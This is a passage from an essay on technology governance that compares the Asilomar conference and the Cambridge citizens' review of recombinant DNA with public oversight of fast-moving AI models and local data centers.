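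Other scholars doubt that Asilomar was such a success. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, argued with two colleagues in 2015 that it was a poor model for governing gene editing because scientists had decided which risks mattered. The scientists concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely set aside ethics and biological weapons. The Cambridge council made a similar complaint in 1976 and responded by letting residents question the experts. An AI company that chooses which dangers to test for is open to the same criticism.

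Cambridge's review board also had an easier subject, because the experiments it studied changed little in the few months it spent learning about them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released its successor two months later, so a citizens' panel working at the same pace would have reported on a model that had already been replaced. It could still have reached useful conclusions about a data center, which stays in place for decades.

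Refusing the older technologies was also less of a sacrifice for the people who did it. British shoppers switched from GM tomato purée to another can. American utilities turned from nuclear plants to coal, and the resulting air pollution mostly harmed other people. Someone who votes against a local data center doesn't have to give up AI, because a chatbot works just as well when it runs in another state.
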